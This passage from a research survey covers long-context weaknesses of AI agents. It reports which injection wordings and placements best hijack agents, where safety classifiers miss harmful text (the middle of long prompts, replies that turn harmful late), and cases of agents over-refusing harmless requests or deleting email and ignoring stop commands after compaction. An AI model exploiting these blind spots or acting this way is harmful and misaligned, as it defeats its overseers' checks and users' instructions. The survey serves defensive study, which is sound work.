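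Wording mattered at least as much as position. In code review, a plain demand for approval succeeded 34% of the time against the same Llama model, compared with 87% for text that impersonated someone in authority. For email summaries, the same change in wording raised success from 21% to 70%.

### Position within a chain of tool calls

A tool result is the newest text in the context when it arrives, whether it comes from the first call or the fifth. An instruction planted in a later result therefore has more text before it, but is just as close to the agent's next step as one planted in an earlier result was when it arrived.

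Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which call returned the planted text in 20 scenarios, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarizing a financial report. GPT-4o-mini produced these results:

| Call that returned the text | Runs that reached that call | Runs that followed the text | Success rate (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 12 | 60% |
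| 2nd | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3rd | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline occurred because the agent finished its task before reaching the injected text. Every scenario was designed for three tool calls, so an agent would see text in a fourth or fifth result only if it made extra calls.

Among the runs that reached the text, the share that followed it fell from 67% at the first call to 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that by then the agent had built up enough legitimate context to treat the planted instruction as irrelevant. But the samples are so small that a difference this large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18, Fisher's exact test). In one of the two successes listed under the third call, the agent had used that tool first, not third.

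Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injected text at any depth. When the text was in the first tool result, the model answered without calling any tool in 9 of 20 runs, so it never saw the text. Only the other 11 runs, in which it used at least one tool and didn't follow the text, are evidence of resistance.

Guo and colleagues ran 1,440 tests that varied the order in which agents read workplace applications such as Slack and GitHub. Attack success hardly changed across all 24 possible orders. Attacks on GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded in these applications, which left little room for an effect to show. Even so, the result does not support the idea that an agent becomes more resistant as its task progresses.

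Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool result as a low-effort defense, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks happened there. This would be a poor general rule. In the four scenarios about files, the attack succeeded twice at the first call and three times at the second, because the agent had to find a file before it could read one. The best place to check is wherever the task first brings in outside text.

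### Position on a page or in a project

Many agents receive a web page as text, such as a list of its headings, buttons and links. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed injections in four parts of a copy of LinkedIn and counted how often agents clicked a planted link or button. The user wanted to know whether a job candidate could legally work in the European Union. In one version of the task, the user told the agent to check the candidate's "About" section, and in the other only to check the profile. The success rates are averages for three open models.

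| Place of the injected text | User named the "About" section | User named only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the main feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the main feed | 7% | 9% |
| Candidate's "About" section | 59% | 52% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |

The differences are far larger than those within documents, but layout probably isn't the main cause. The agent had to leave the feed and open the profile to find the answer, so text in the "About" section was where it would look for useful information. Directing the agent there made the attack slightly more successful. To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, an experiment would have to move both the planted text and the answer to the user's question around the page.

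Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in software projects. GPT-5.4 followed the same planted text 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file, which normally contains instructions for developers, as in a code or data file. Two of the seven harmful actions account for most of this difference. For the one that succeeded most often, the rate was 86% in a README, 61% in a to-do file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. These rates exclude runs in which the agent never opened the file, so the difference isn't just because it opened some files more often. The researchers call this a trust region effect, in which agents give some parts of their environment more authority than others.

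The page's format also affects how often models follow injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Models followed them 3.9% of the time when the software supplied the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when it supplied the HTML, the code that describes the page's structure. The HTML may help larger models tell which text is part of the page's normal content. But some small models failed to produce a usable answer from the much longer HTML, which also lowers the attack success rate.

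### Defenses that use position

If later text has more influence, a developer can try to counter injected text by repeating the user's request after each tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this reduced attack success against GPT-4o to 28%. Their paper gives the rate without the defense as 48% in one place and 58% in another. When there was no attack, the repetition also raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 69% to 86%. The researchers doubt that the defense would withstand an attacker who anticipated it.

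*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested this defense and others in short and long contexts. It used 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer and an injection. To create the long contexts, a model expanded the text before and after the answer to about 4,000 words in total, leaving the question and the sentence that answers it unchanged. The table gives average attack success across five kinds of injection for Llama-3.1-70B.

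| Defense | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 43% | 81% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| User's question repeated after the data | 29% | 25% |

Extra text hardly changed the undefended result, either for this model or for the two others tested. But it eliminated the benefit of both warnings. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Distance could also be part of the cause, because the reminder comes before the data and the extra text moved it further from the reply. The repeated question stayed close to the reply and remained effective.

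On LongPIBench, though, repeating the task barely helped, reducing average attack success against the smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 98% to 96%. The kind of attack may explain the difference. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the planted text contained a competing task, such as writing an advertisement, and repeating the user's question directs the model back to the original task. On LongPIBench, the planted text was usually an instruction to give a particular verdict on the user's task. Repeating "review this paper," for example, doesn't contradict an instruction to give the paper a high score.

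Some defenses don't depend on how the model weighs injected text. One in AgentDojo has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and then blocks the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%. An agent that only needs to summarize an email would have no tool for sending one, so a planted line could not make it forward an address. The line could still distort the summary, and in 17% of the test cases the attacker needed only tools that the user's task also required.

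### Defenses that use role

Developers can also train a model to respond to a text's role instead of its position. OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024 in which system text outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool results. Developers train the model on examples in which these levels conflict and reward replies that follow the higher-ranked text. In the shop, the rule about addresses would then override an employee's request, and the employee's request would override any instruction in an email, whether at the top or the bottom.

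A simpler version has only two levels, trusted instructions and untrusted data. Developers fine-tune the model on inputs with planted instructions, training it to prefer a reply that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted text. Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, works this way. It has a separate role for untrusted input, so the software can label a document as data.

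Position may still matter in a long document. The chat template marks a role only at the edges of a text, so a planted line can be thousands of tokens from the marker that identifies it as untrusted. The model has to use attention to carry that information across the distance, and attention can be diluted in a long context.

Training against injection can also teach a model to use position as a shortcut for detecting attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gave fine-tuned models two harmless tasks in sequence. Refusal rates for the second task were often above 50%, and in some cases as high as 90%, although the models handled the same task correctly on its own. They were more likely to reject a task the later it came, presumably because the planted instructions in their training data usually came after the legitimate ones. An employee who pastes in a document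 and then adds a second, harmless request could be refused, while an attack in an unexpected place might get through.

### Why Meta SecAlign failed on long documents

Meta SecAlign 8B had attack success rates of 0% or 1% on three benchmarks with short inputs. On LongPIBench's synthetic documents, the rate was 100% for paper reviews and résumés, 71% for code reviews and 40% for email summaries. On real résumés it was also 100%, compared with 42% for the model without the SecAlign defense.

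The change of task could explain some of this. On the short benchmarks, planted instructions are typically unrelated to the user's request, which makes them easier to recognize. On LongPIBench, the planted text resembles information relevant to the decision, such as a false endorsement from conference organizers. The attack may also have changed, because the paper names two different attacks for the same results.

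Liu and colleagues therefore tested an attack on paper reviews, keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same and varying only how much of the paper the model received.

| Text supplied | No defense | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 92% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 78% |

The figures for the full paper appear to be wrong. They match the averages across all four tasks, whereas the study elsewhere reports 100% for paper reviews, both with no defense and with Meta SecAlign. Either way, the defense worked on the abstract and failed on the full paper, so the task and the wording of the attack can't fully explain the difference. As in Phan and colleagues' experiment, the extra text did little to strengthen the injection but greatly weakened the defense.

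This is good evidence that length has an effect, but it doesn't isolate position, because adding sections can also change how far the planted text is from both the trusted instruction and the reply. Liu and colleagues name dilution and position as possible causes and don't claim to distinguish them. A follow-up could keep the full paper and vary where the planted text appears in it. They did this for the undefended model but not for Meta SecAlign.

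The results may also be weak evidence about larger models. Six of the eight models in the main tests have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The position test used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Liu and colleagues warn that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign may be more robust.

### Results on larger and newer models

Newer models resist injection better in many tests, but not consistently. On LongPIBench, planted text that impersonated an authority succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, averaged over four tasks. Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time.

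Attacks usually succeed less often when they aim to make an agent take a harmful action. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports an average success rate of 19.6% across its models, with 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and concealed it, which is a much stricter standard than producing a biased review. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability.

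None of these three results shows the effect of position. The best evidence for recent models is Guo and colleagues' work on GPT-5.4, in which the type of file mattered much more than the place within it. Other agents had different weak points. In tasks that used tools, GPT-4o was most susceptible to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in shared documents and calendar entries. In coding tasks, Gemini opened README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so an attack placed there would usually go unread. An operator who changes models would therefore have to repeat the tests to learn which sources of outside text need the most protection.

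## How safety classifiers miss harmful passages in long text

Many companies supplement the main model's refusals with a safety classifier (or guardrail), a separate model that labels a prompt or reply safe or unsafe. Most of these classifiers are also transformers, so long text can dilute their attention just as it dilutes the main model's.

### What a classifier reads and returns

The prompt format in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation is typical, with a statement of the task, a numbered list of unsafe categories such as violent crimes and hate, the conversation, and a closing instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories. When it checks a reply, it also needs the user's message as context. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the probability of the first output token serves as a score, and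 an operator can set a threshold for it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text.

Some classifiers return more detail. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives an overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. Developers should treat these as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a third label, "controversial", and a streaming version that labels each token of a reply as the main model generates it.

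Two rates describe a classifier's accuracy. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe texts that it labels unsafe, and safe recall is the share of safe texts that it labels safe. The false alarm rate is 100% minus safe recall. A classifier that labels everything safe has an unsafe recall of 0% and a safe recall of 100%.

### Unsafe passages in up to 32,000 words

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short texts with known labels from 17 safety benchmarks and inserted each into harmless text at a relative position of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step. They named the test SafetyNIAH, after the "needle in a haystack" tests of whether models can find a fact in a long document. The filler came from English Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded any piece that at least one of several classifiers labeled unsafe. Of the 30,400 resulting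 texts, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage and the rest contained a safe one.

They report results for 15 classifiers with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. The 15 include only 13 different models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear twice, once with "controversial" counted as unsafe (strict) and once with it counted as safe (loose). The table shows six of the 15.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
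|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% | 84% | 57% |

Across all 15 classifiers, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest texts, while safe recall changed by only 1.3 points. (The paper reports this change as a fall, but the figures in its table average to a rise.) Safe recall rose for 11 of the classifiers, by up to 17 points, because they labeled more of everything safe. It fell for the other four, which often produced output that the software couldn't read as a verdict. On the longest texts, 6.5% to 40% of their outputs were unreadable,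 and the researchers counted each as an error. WildGuard's near-zero recall is therefore partly a formatting failure. An operator could treat unreadable verdicts as unsafe, which would catch more harmful text but still raise false alarms on safe text.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the largest model, held up best, losing 15 points. PolyGuard also did well up to 16,000 words, but it had a strong tendency to answer "unsafe" even on short texts, flagging a third of the safe ones at 256 words. Other classifiers failed at ordinary lengths. Llama Guard 3's recall on unsafe texts had dropped to 38% by 1,024 words, about two pages.

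Unsafe recall also fell when Chen and colleagues tested six of the classifiers with other filler in place of the encyclopedia articles. The average drop was 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia articles.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of the whole and also makes the whole longer. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the target length. These texts are just as long but contain no harmless filler.

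Averaged over the 13 models (with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting), unsafe recall fell 51 points with harmless filler, from 76% to 25%, and 18 points with the repeated passage, from 85% to 68%. Length alone can account for the 18 points, which leaves about 33 for dilution. That estimate is probably a little too high, because repetition puts a copy of the passage at every position, including the favorable ones, and so removes position effects along with dilution.

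Two other studies suggest that the balance depends on the classifier and the kind of text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a classifier that compares a model's hidden state at the last token of a text with its hidden states for 100 labeled examples. Ronchetti measured accuracy as the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy was 0.74 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55 for those over 1,000. The long unsafe prompts contained signs of harm throughout, much like Chen and colleagues' repeated passages, so dilution should have been mild. Replacing the short labeled examples with longer ones raised accuracy to 0.72, which indicates that most of this classifier's loss came from comparing long texts with short ones.

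In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries, as a search system would. With five passages, the verdicts of five classifiers changed in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the disruption, and for three of the classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, adding more, up to ten, made little difference. They conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

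This is hard to reconcile with Llama Guard 3's 28-point loss by 1,024 words on SafetyNIAH. The results may differ because She and colleagues combined the query and the passages with a standard template, which may have helped the classifier tell them apart. In Chen and colleagues' texts, the unsafe passage began in the middle of other prose.

The two studies also disagree about the effect of related filler. She et al. found that relevant passages usually changed verdicts on replies more than random ones did, though the effect was modest. On SafetyNIAH, filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. Chen et al. suggest that same-topic filler keeps the risky subject active in the model.

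### Ends, middle and the start of a reply

The position of the passage mattered more as the text grew. In prompts, classifiers found unsafe passages more often at the two ends than at the three positions in between, by an average of 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%. Veseli and colleagues found the reverse in question answering, where the start lost its advantage as the window filled. But 32,768 words is more than 40,000 tokens, which may be more than some of these classifiers can handle, and unreadable verdicts were common at that length.

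In replies, classifiers did best at every length when the unsafe passage came first, and they did no better when it came at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues think classifiers check both ends of a user's message for instructions but check mainly the beginning of a reply for signs of danger. When safety-trained models refuse, they usually do so in their first few words, so a classifier trained on their replies could learn to rely on the opening. It would then be weakest on a reply that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

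The gap between the ends and the middle of a text varied widely by model. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, it was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B and 38 for GuardReasoner-8B. Both write out a rationale as well as a verdict, so reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier will detect harmful passages in the middle. WildGuard and ShieldGemma had almost no gap, but only because they missed nearly all harmful passages at those lengths.

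General models can show a similar weakness when they work on material that contains harmful text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, produced harmful responses most often when the harmful text was in the middle of the material. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer harmful responses when it was in the middle than when it was at the start.

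### General models looking for harmful sentences

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) set a more demanding task, in which models had to locate the harm as well as detect it. They gave three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked for the numbers of those that were toxic, offensive or hateful.

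When the models were given one sentence at a time, they rarely missed harmful sentences but flagged many harmless ones. Llama-3-8B labeled 71% of the sentences in one dataset as hate speech, when only 38% were. When given a long list, it flagged close to the correct share of sentences but often picked the wrong ones.

The study varied both the number of harmless sentences and the share of harmful ones:

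- When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of those they flagged were harmless. This test mixes dilution with length, as SafetyNIAH's main test does.
- When they kept the length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%, the models found more of the harmful sentences. Length can't explain this result. The best balance between recognizing harmful and harmless sentences came at a share of about 25%, because beyond that the models became too ready to flag.

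These patterns held from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for the two models with larger context windows. The models detected explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

To test the effect of position, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list that was 25% harmful. The models generally did best when the harmful sentences came first and worst when they came last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third than the first on two of the three datasets. SafetyNIAH shows no such disadvantage at the end of a prompt, except at the greatest length. The form of the task may explain the difference. The instruction came before the list, so the last sentences were furthest from it, whereas Llama Guard 3 gets instructions both before and after the text. The models also had to give the sentence numbers in ascending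 order, so an answer that stopped early would have missed the last ones. The study tested neither explanation.

### From attention to score to verdict

Chen and colleagues looked inside six classifiers to see how dilution leads to a wrong verdict. On unsafe texts, they measured how much attention the last input token gives to the unsafe passage, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", and the verdict. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If the difference is positive, the classifier answers "unsafe".

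As the text grew 128 times longer, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of only 3 to 5. Evenly spread attention would have fallen by a factor of 128, so the classifiers offset much of the dilution. The score difference still shrank in all six classifiers, and in several it often became negative. When the unsafe passage was repeated, attention to unsafe text rose and the score difference did not shrink systematically.

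The three measures also moved together across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and score, 0.83 between score and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They describe this as consistent with mediation, meaning that dilution could cause wrong verdicts through its effect on attention and score. They don't call it proof, because an unmeasured factor could drive all three measures.

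The high correlation between the score difference and the verdict is also uninformative, because the verdict follows almost by definition from the score difference. After controlling for length, much of the remaining variation is presumably between models. A classifier that attends more to unsafe text than other classifiers do may perform better for many reasons, regardless of how its attention changes as a text gets longer.

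Hiding parts of the text from the classifiers provides stronger evidence. On texts of 8,192 words or more, the six classifiers caught 47.8% of the unsafe passages. When the researchers hid all the filler, this rose to 70.2%. When they hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the classifiers still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time, even though they could see no harmful text.

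The researchers then increased attention to the unsafe passage in the 5% of attention heads that focused on such passages most consistently. Multiplying this attention by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore influences the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the recall lost in long texts. Much of the information may reach the last token through other heads or intermediate tokens, which this intervention left unchanged.

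### Checking in chunks

If an unsafe passage is too small a part of the text for a classifier to detect, an operator can split the text into chunks, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word chunk. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends this approach for a small classifier that detects attacks on a model's instructions and can read only 512 tokens at once.

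The price is more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance to make one. If each of n chunks has a false alarm rate of f and the errors are independent, the share of safe texts that get flagged is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and 64 chunks, this is 47%. With f = 4%, the rate Meta reports for Llama Guard 3 on its own test of English replies, it is 93%. Chen and colleagues measured the following rates, averaged over six classifiers (the number of chunks is in parentheses).

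| Length of the text | 512-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 64-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 14% (1) | 14% (1) | 18% (2) | 22% (4) |
| 4,096 words | 22% (8) | 28% (16) | 35% (32) | 44% (64) |
| 32,768 words | 35% (64) | 45% (128) | 58% (256) | 75% (512) |

With 512-word chunks, the false alarm rate rose from 14% for one chunk to 35% for 64. If errors were independent, a rate of about 0.4% for each added chunk would produce that increase. That per-chunk rate is unusually low, probably because the researchers had already removed filler that classifiers labeled unsafe. Real documents, such as crime reports or medical records, would contain many more borderline passages.

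The full method limits the number of chunks and runs the ordinary check first. If the text passes, the method uses the chunk size that worked best for texts of that length, with separate settings for prompts and replies. This raised the six classifiers' average F1 score on SafetyNIAH from 65 to 82. F1 combines unsafe recall R with precision P, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, as 2PR/(P + R). At 32,768 words, the score rose from 40 to 79, with about three times the computation. The false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

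Whether this is a good trade depends on how common unsafe texts are. They made up 58% of SafetyNIAH. If only one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the same change would add about 125 false alarms per 1,000 texts and catch at most one more unsafe text. In that case, an operator could send flagged texts to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them. Chunking also helped some classifiers much more than others. Averaged over five benchmarks, it raised NemotronGuardV3's score by 40 points but left PolyGuard's unchanged.

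Chunking can't detect harm that appears only when a reader combines distant parts of a text, as with the inferred requests that Fu and colleagues tested. It can also split a passage in two, since these chunks don't overlap. A chunk from late in a reply may look harmless unless the software includes the user's request with it.

### Sharpening attention heads

Chen and colleagues' second remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole. It takes a small set of heads that focus on unsafe passages and divides their attention scores by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, which widens the differences between scores. In the earlier dilution example, a 200-token passage with a score advantage of 3 got 4% of the attention in a context of 100,000 tokens. With τ = 0.5, the advantage doubles to 6 and the share rises to 45%. The method works without first locating the unsafe passage, but it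 helps only if the head already gives that passage higher scores than the rest of the text.

On SafetyNIAH, sharpening raised the average F1 score from 65 to 76, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 21.9%. It used up to 1.8 times as much computing as the ordinary check. Sharpening needs less computing than chunking and causes fewer false alarms, but it recovers less of the loss and requires access to the classifier's internal computation.

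### Taking the maximum instead of the average

Some developers use a probe on the main model's hidden states instead of a separate language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts in which code surrounded the request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they asked three Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

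| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe that weights tokens by attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring 10-token window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up 20 single-token maximums | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |
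| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 0.2% |

The first probe suffers from dilution because it averages over all the tokens. If 50 tokens signal an attack and 900,000 don't, the average hardly changes. Taking the highest-scoring window removes this problem, much as chunking does, but it carries the same risk of false alarms, since one wrongly high score anywhere in a million tokens can flag the whole text. The probe with 20 single-token maximums flagged most of the harmless prompts. The 10-token window avoided most of these errors because a single odd token had less effect on its score.

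Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro missed no more attacks in long prompts than in short ones, although they processed each prompt whole. The much weaker Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts. The losses on SafetyNIAH, where no classifier had more than 20 billion parameters, may therefore reflect a weakness of small classifiers more than of language models in general.

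## What happens to safety instructions when the window fills

A standing rule can become less effective while it is still in the context, but in a long session the software that runs an agent may also delete it. An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its window holds, so the software has to shorten the context, usually by compaction, which replaces older text with a summary.

### How compaction works

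Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent to answer several hundred complaints and adds, "Draft the replies, but don't send any until I've read them." The agent reads emails and drafts replies until its context is nearly full. The software then does the following:

1. It compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens in the service that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, it is 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.
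2. Once the context passes the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far.
3. It puts the summary in place of the older messages.
4. The agent carries on from the summary. When the context fills again, the process repeats, and the model often writes the new summary partly from the old one.

The summary is tiny compared with the text it replaces. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had models summarize sessions of 100,000 tokens, the summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the material. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps, and doesn't mention restrictions. The shop's agent doesn't need the ban on sending to draft the next reply, so a summary that omits it can still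 look complete.

### Why the oldest instructions are most exposed

People usually set limits at the start of a session, and compaction removes or summarizes the oldest text first. Microsoft's *Compaction* describes methods that do this and leave the newest messages unchanged. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a way to keep recent turns word for word.

Even when a summary covers the whole session, it is less likely to include an early instruction than a late one. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints, such as a ban on opening files in a confidential folder, at different points in sessions where an agent used tools. GPT-oss-120b then summarized each session using the summarization prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The table shows how many summaries kept the constraint.

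| Place of the constraint | Session of 50,000 tokens | Session of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes after the session. Dilution alone wouldn't explain it, because doubling the length also dilutes a constraint at the end, yet retention there hardly changed. Text at the very start also lacked the advantage over the middle that it had in the U-shaped curves for finding facts.

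An early instruction also goes through more summaries than a later one. If each summary kept a rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would remain after five summaries about 33% of the time.

### A weak rule and a missing rule

In a long context, a rule may get little attention, but the model can still read it, and a reminder can strengthen its effect. Once a summary has left the rule out, the model can't attend to it at all, however short the new context is. Telling the model to follow its earlier instructions won't help, because it no longer has them.

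Compaction can increase the share of attention that goes to text the software exempts from summarizing. In the earlier dilution example, a 200-token rule with a score advantage of 3 would get about 3% of the attention in a context of 150,000 tokens. If compaction cut the context to 2,000 tokens and kept the rule, the rule would get 69%.

The exempt text is usually the system prompt. Microsoft's framework always keeps system messages, and Inspect keeps both system messages and the input that sets the task. *Governance Decay* tested giving agents the same rules through different channels and then compacting the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool result, but did not rise when it was in the system message. The shop's rule about addresses would therefore survive because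 it is in the system prompt, but the employee's ban on sending would not be protected.

Some software reloads instructions from files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually reloads the instruction file in a project's root folder after compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the message history when the agent opens those files, so their original text is lost when that history is summarized. Users can't always check which instructions survived. OpenAI's service, for example, returns the compacted context in an encrypted form that people aren't meant to read.

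### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting email without permission. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes asking the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction in the process. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though that figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

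This explanation is Yue's own diagnosis. The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent's commands but not the summary that could confirm it. Even if the instruction was lost, that would explain only how the deletions began. The screenshot also shows that Yue told the agent to stop three times in about two minutes, while it kept issuing commands. Yue sent those messages after the compaction, so it can't have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have ignored them.

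Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They gave GPT-oss-120b nearly the same instruction and compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. They continued the session five times from each of 20 summaries, using a different short message each time, such as "Keep going." None of the messages approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations.

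OpenClaw's summary prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, yet only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 continuations (37%) when the summary omitted the instruction and in 2 of the 25 (8%) when the summary kept it. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 continuations instead of 30. Losing the instruction evidently made deletion more likely, but keeping or restating it did not always prevent deletion. In one of the 13 failures, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

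No session in the experiment continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. The later stage of the task or the repeated requests to keep going could therefore have caused some of the deletions.

### The same request with and without compaction

*Governance Decay* tests whether agents follow nine rules in three conditions: with the full session in context, after compaction, and when they never received the rule. Each rule is paired with a final request that would break it if carried out. Seven models ran every task three times in each condition, and a program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. No model broke a rule with the full session in context. Agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions after compaction and in 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

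Most of the violations involved rules that the agent could know only from its context. The violation rate for five company rules, such as a spending limit, rose from 0% to 50%. The rate for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points, presumably because training had already taught the models to refuse. A safety test that covers only such norms would miss most of these violations.

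Across 405 compacted sessions, including some where planted text tried to influence the summary, agents broke none of the 90 rules that remained in the summary and 38% of the 315 that didn't. A further test on GLM-5.1 suggests that losing the rule caused the violations. The model never broke a rule in the full session of 5,900 tokens, but did so 60% of the time after reading a summary without the rule. Putting the rule back into that summary stopped the violations. However, a 5,900-token session is too short to show that the model would have followed the rule in an uncompacted session of 150,000 tokens.

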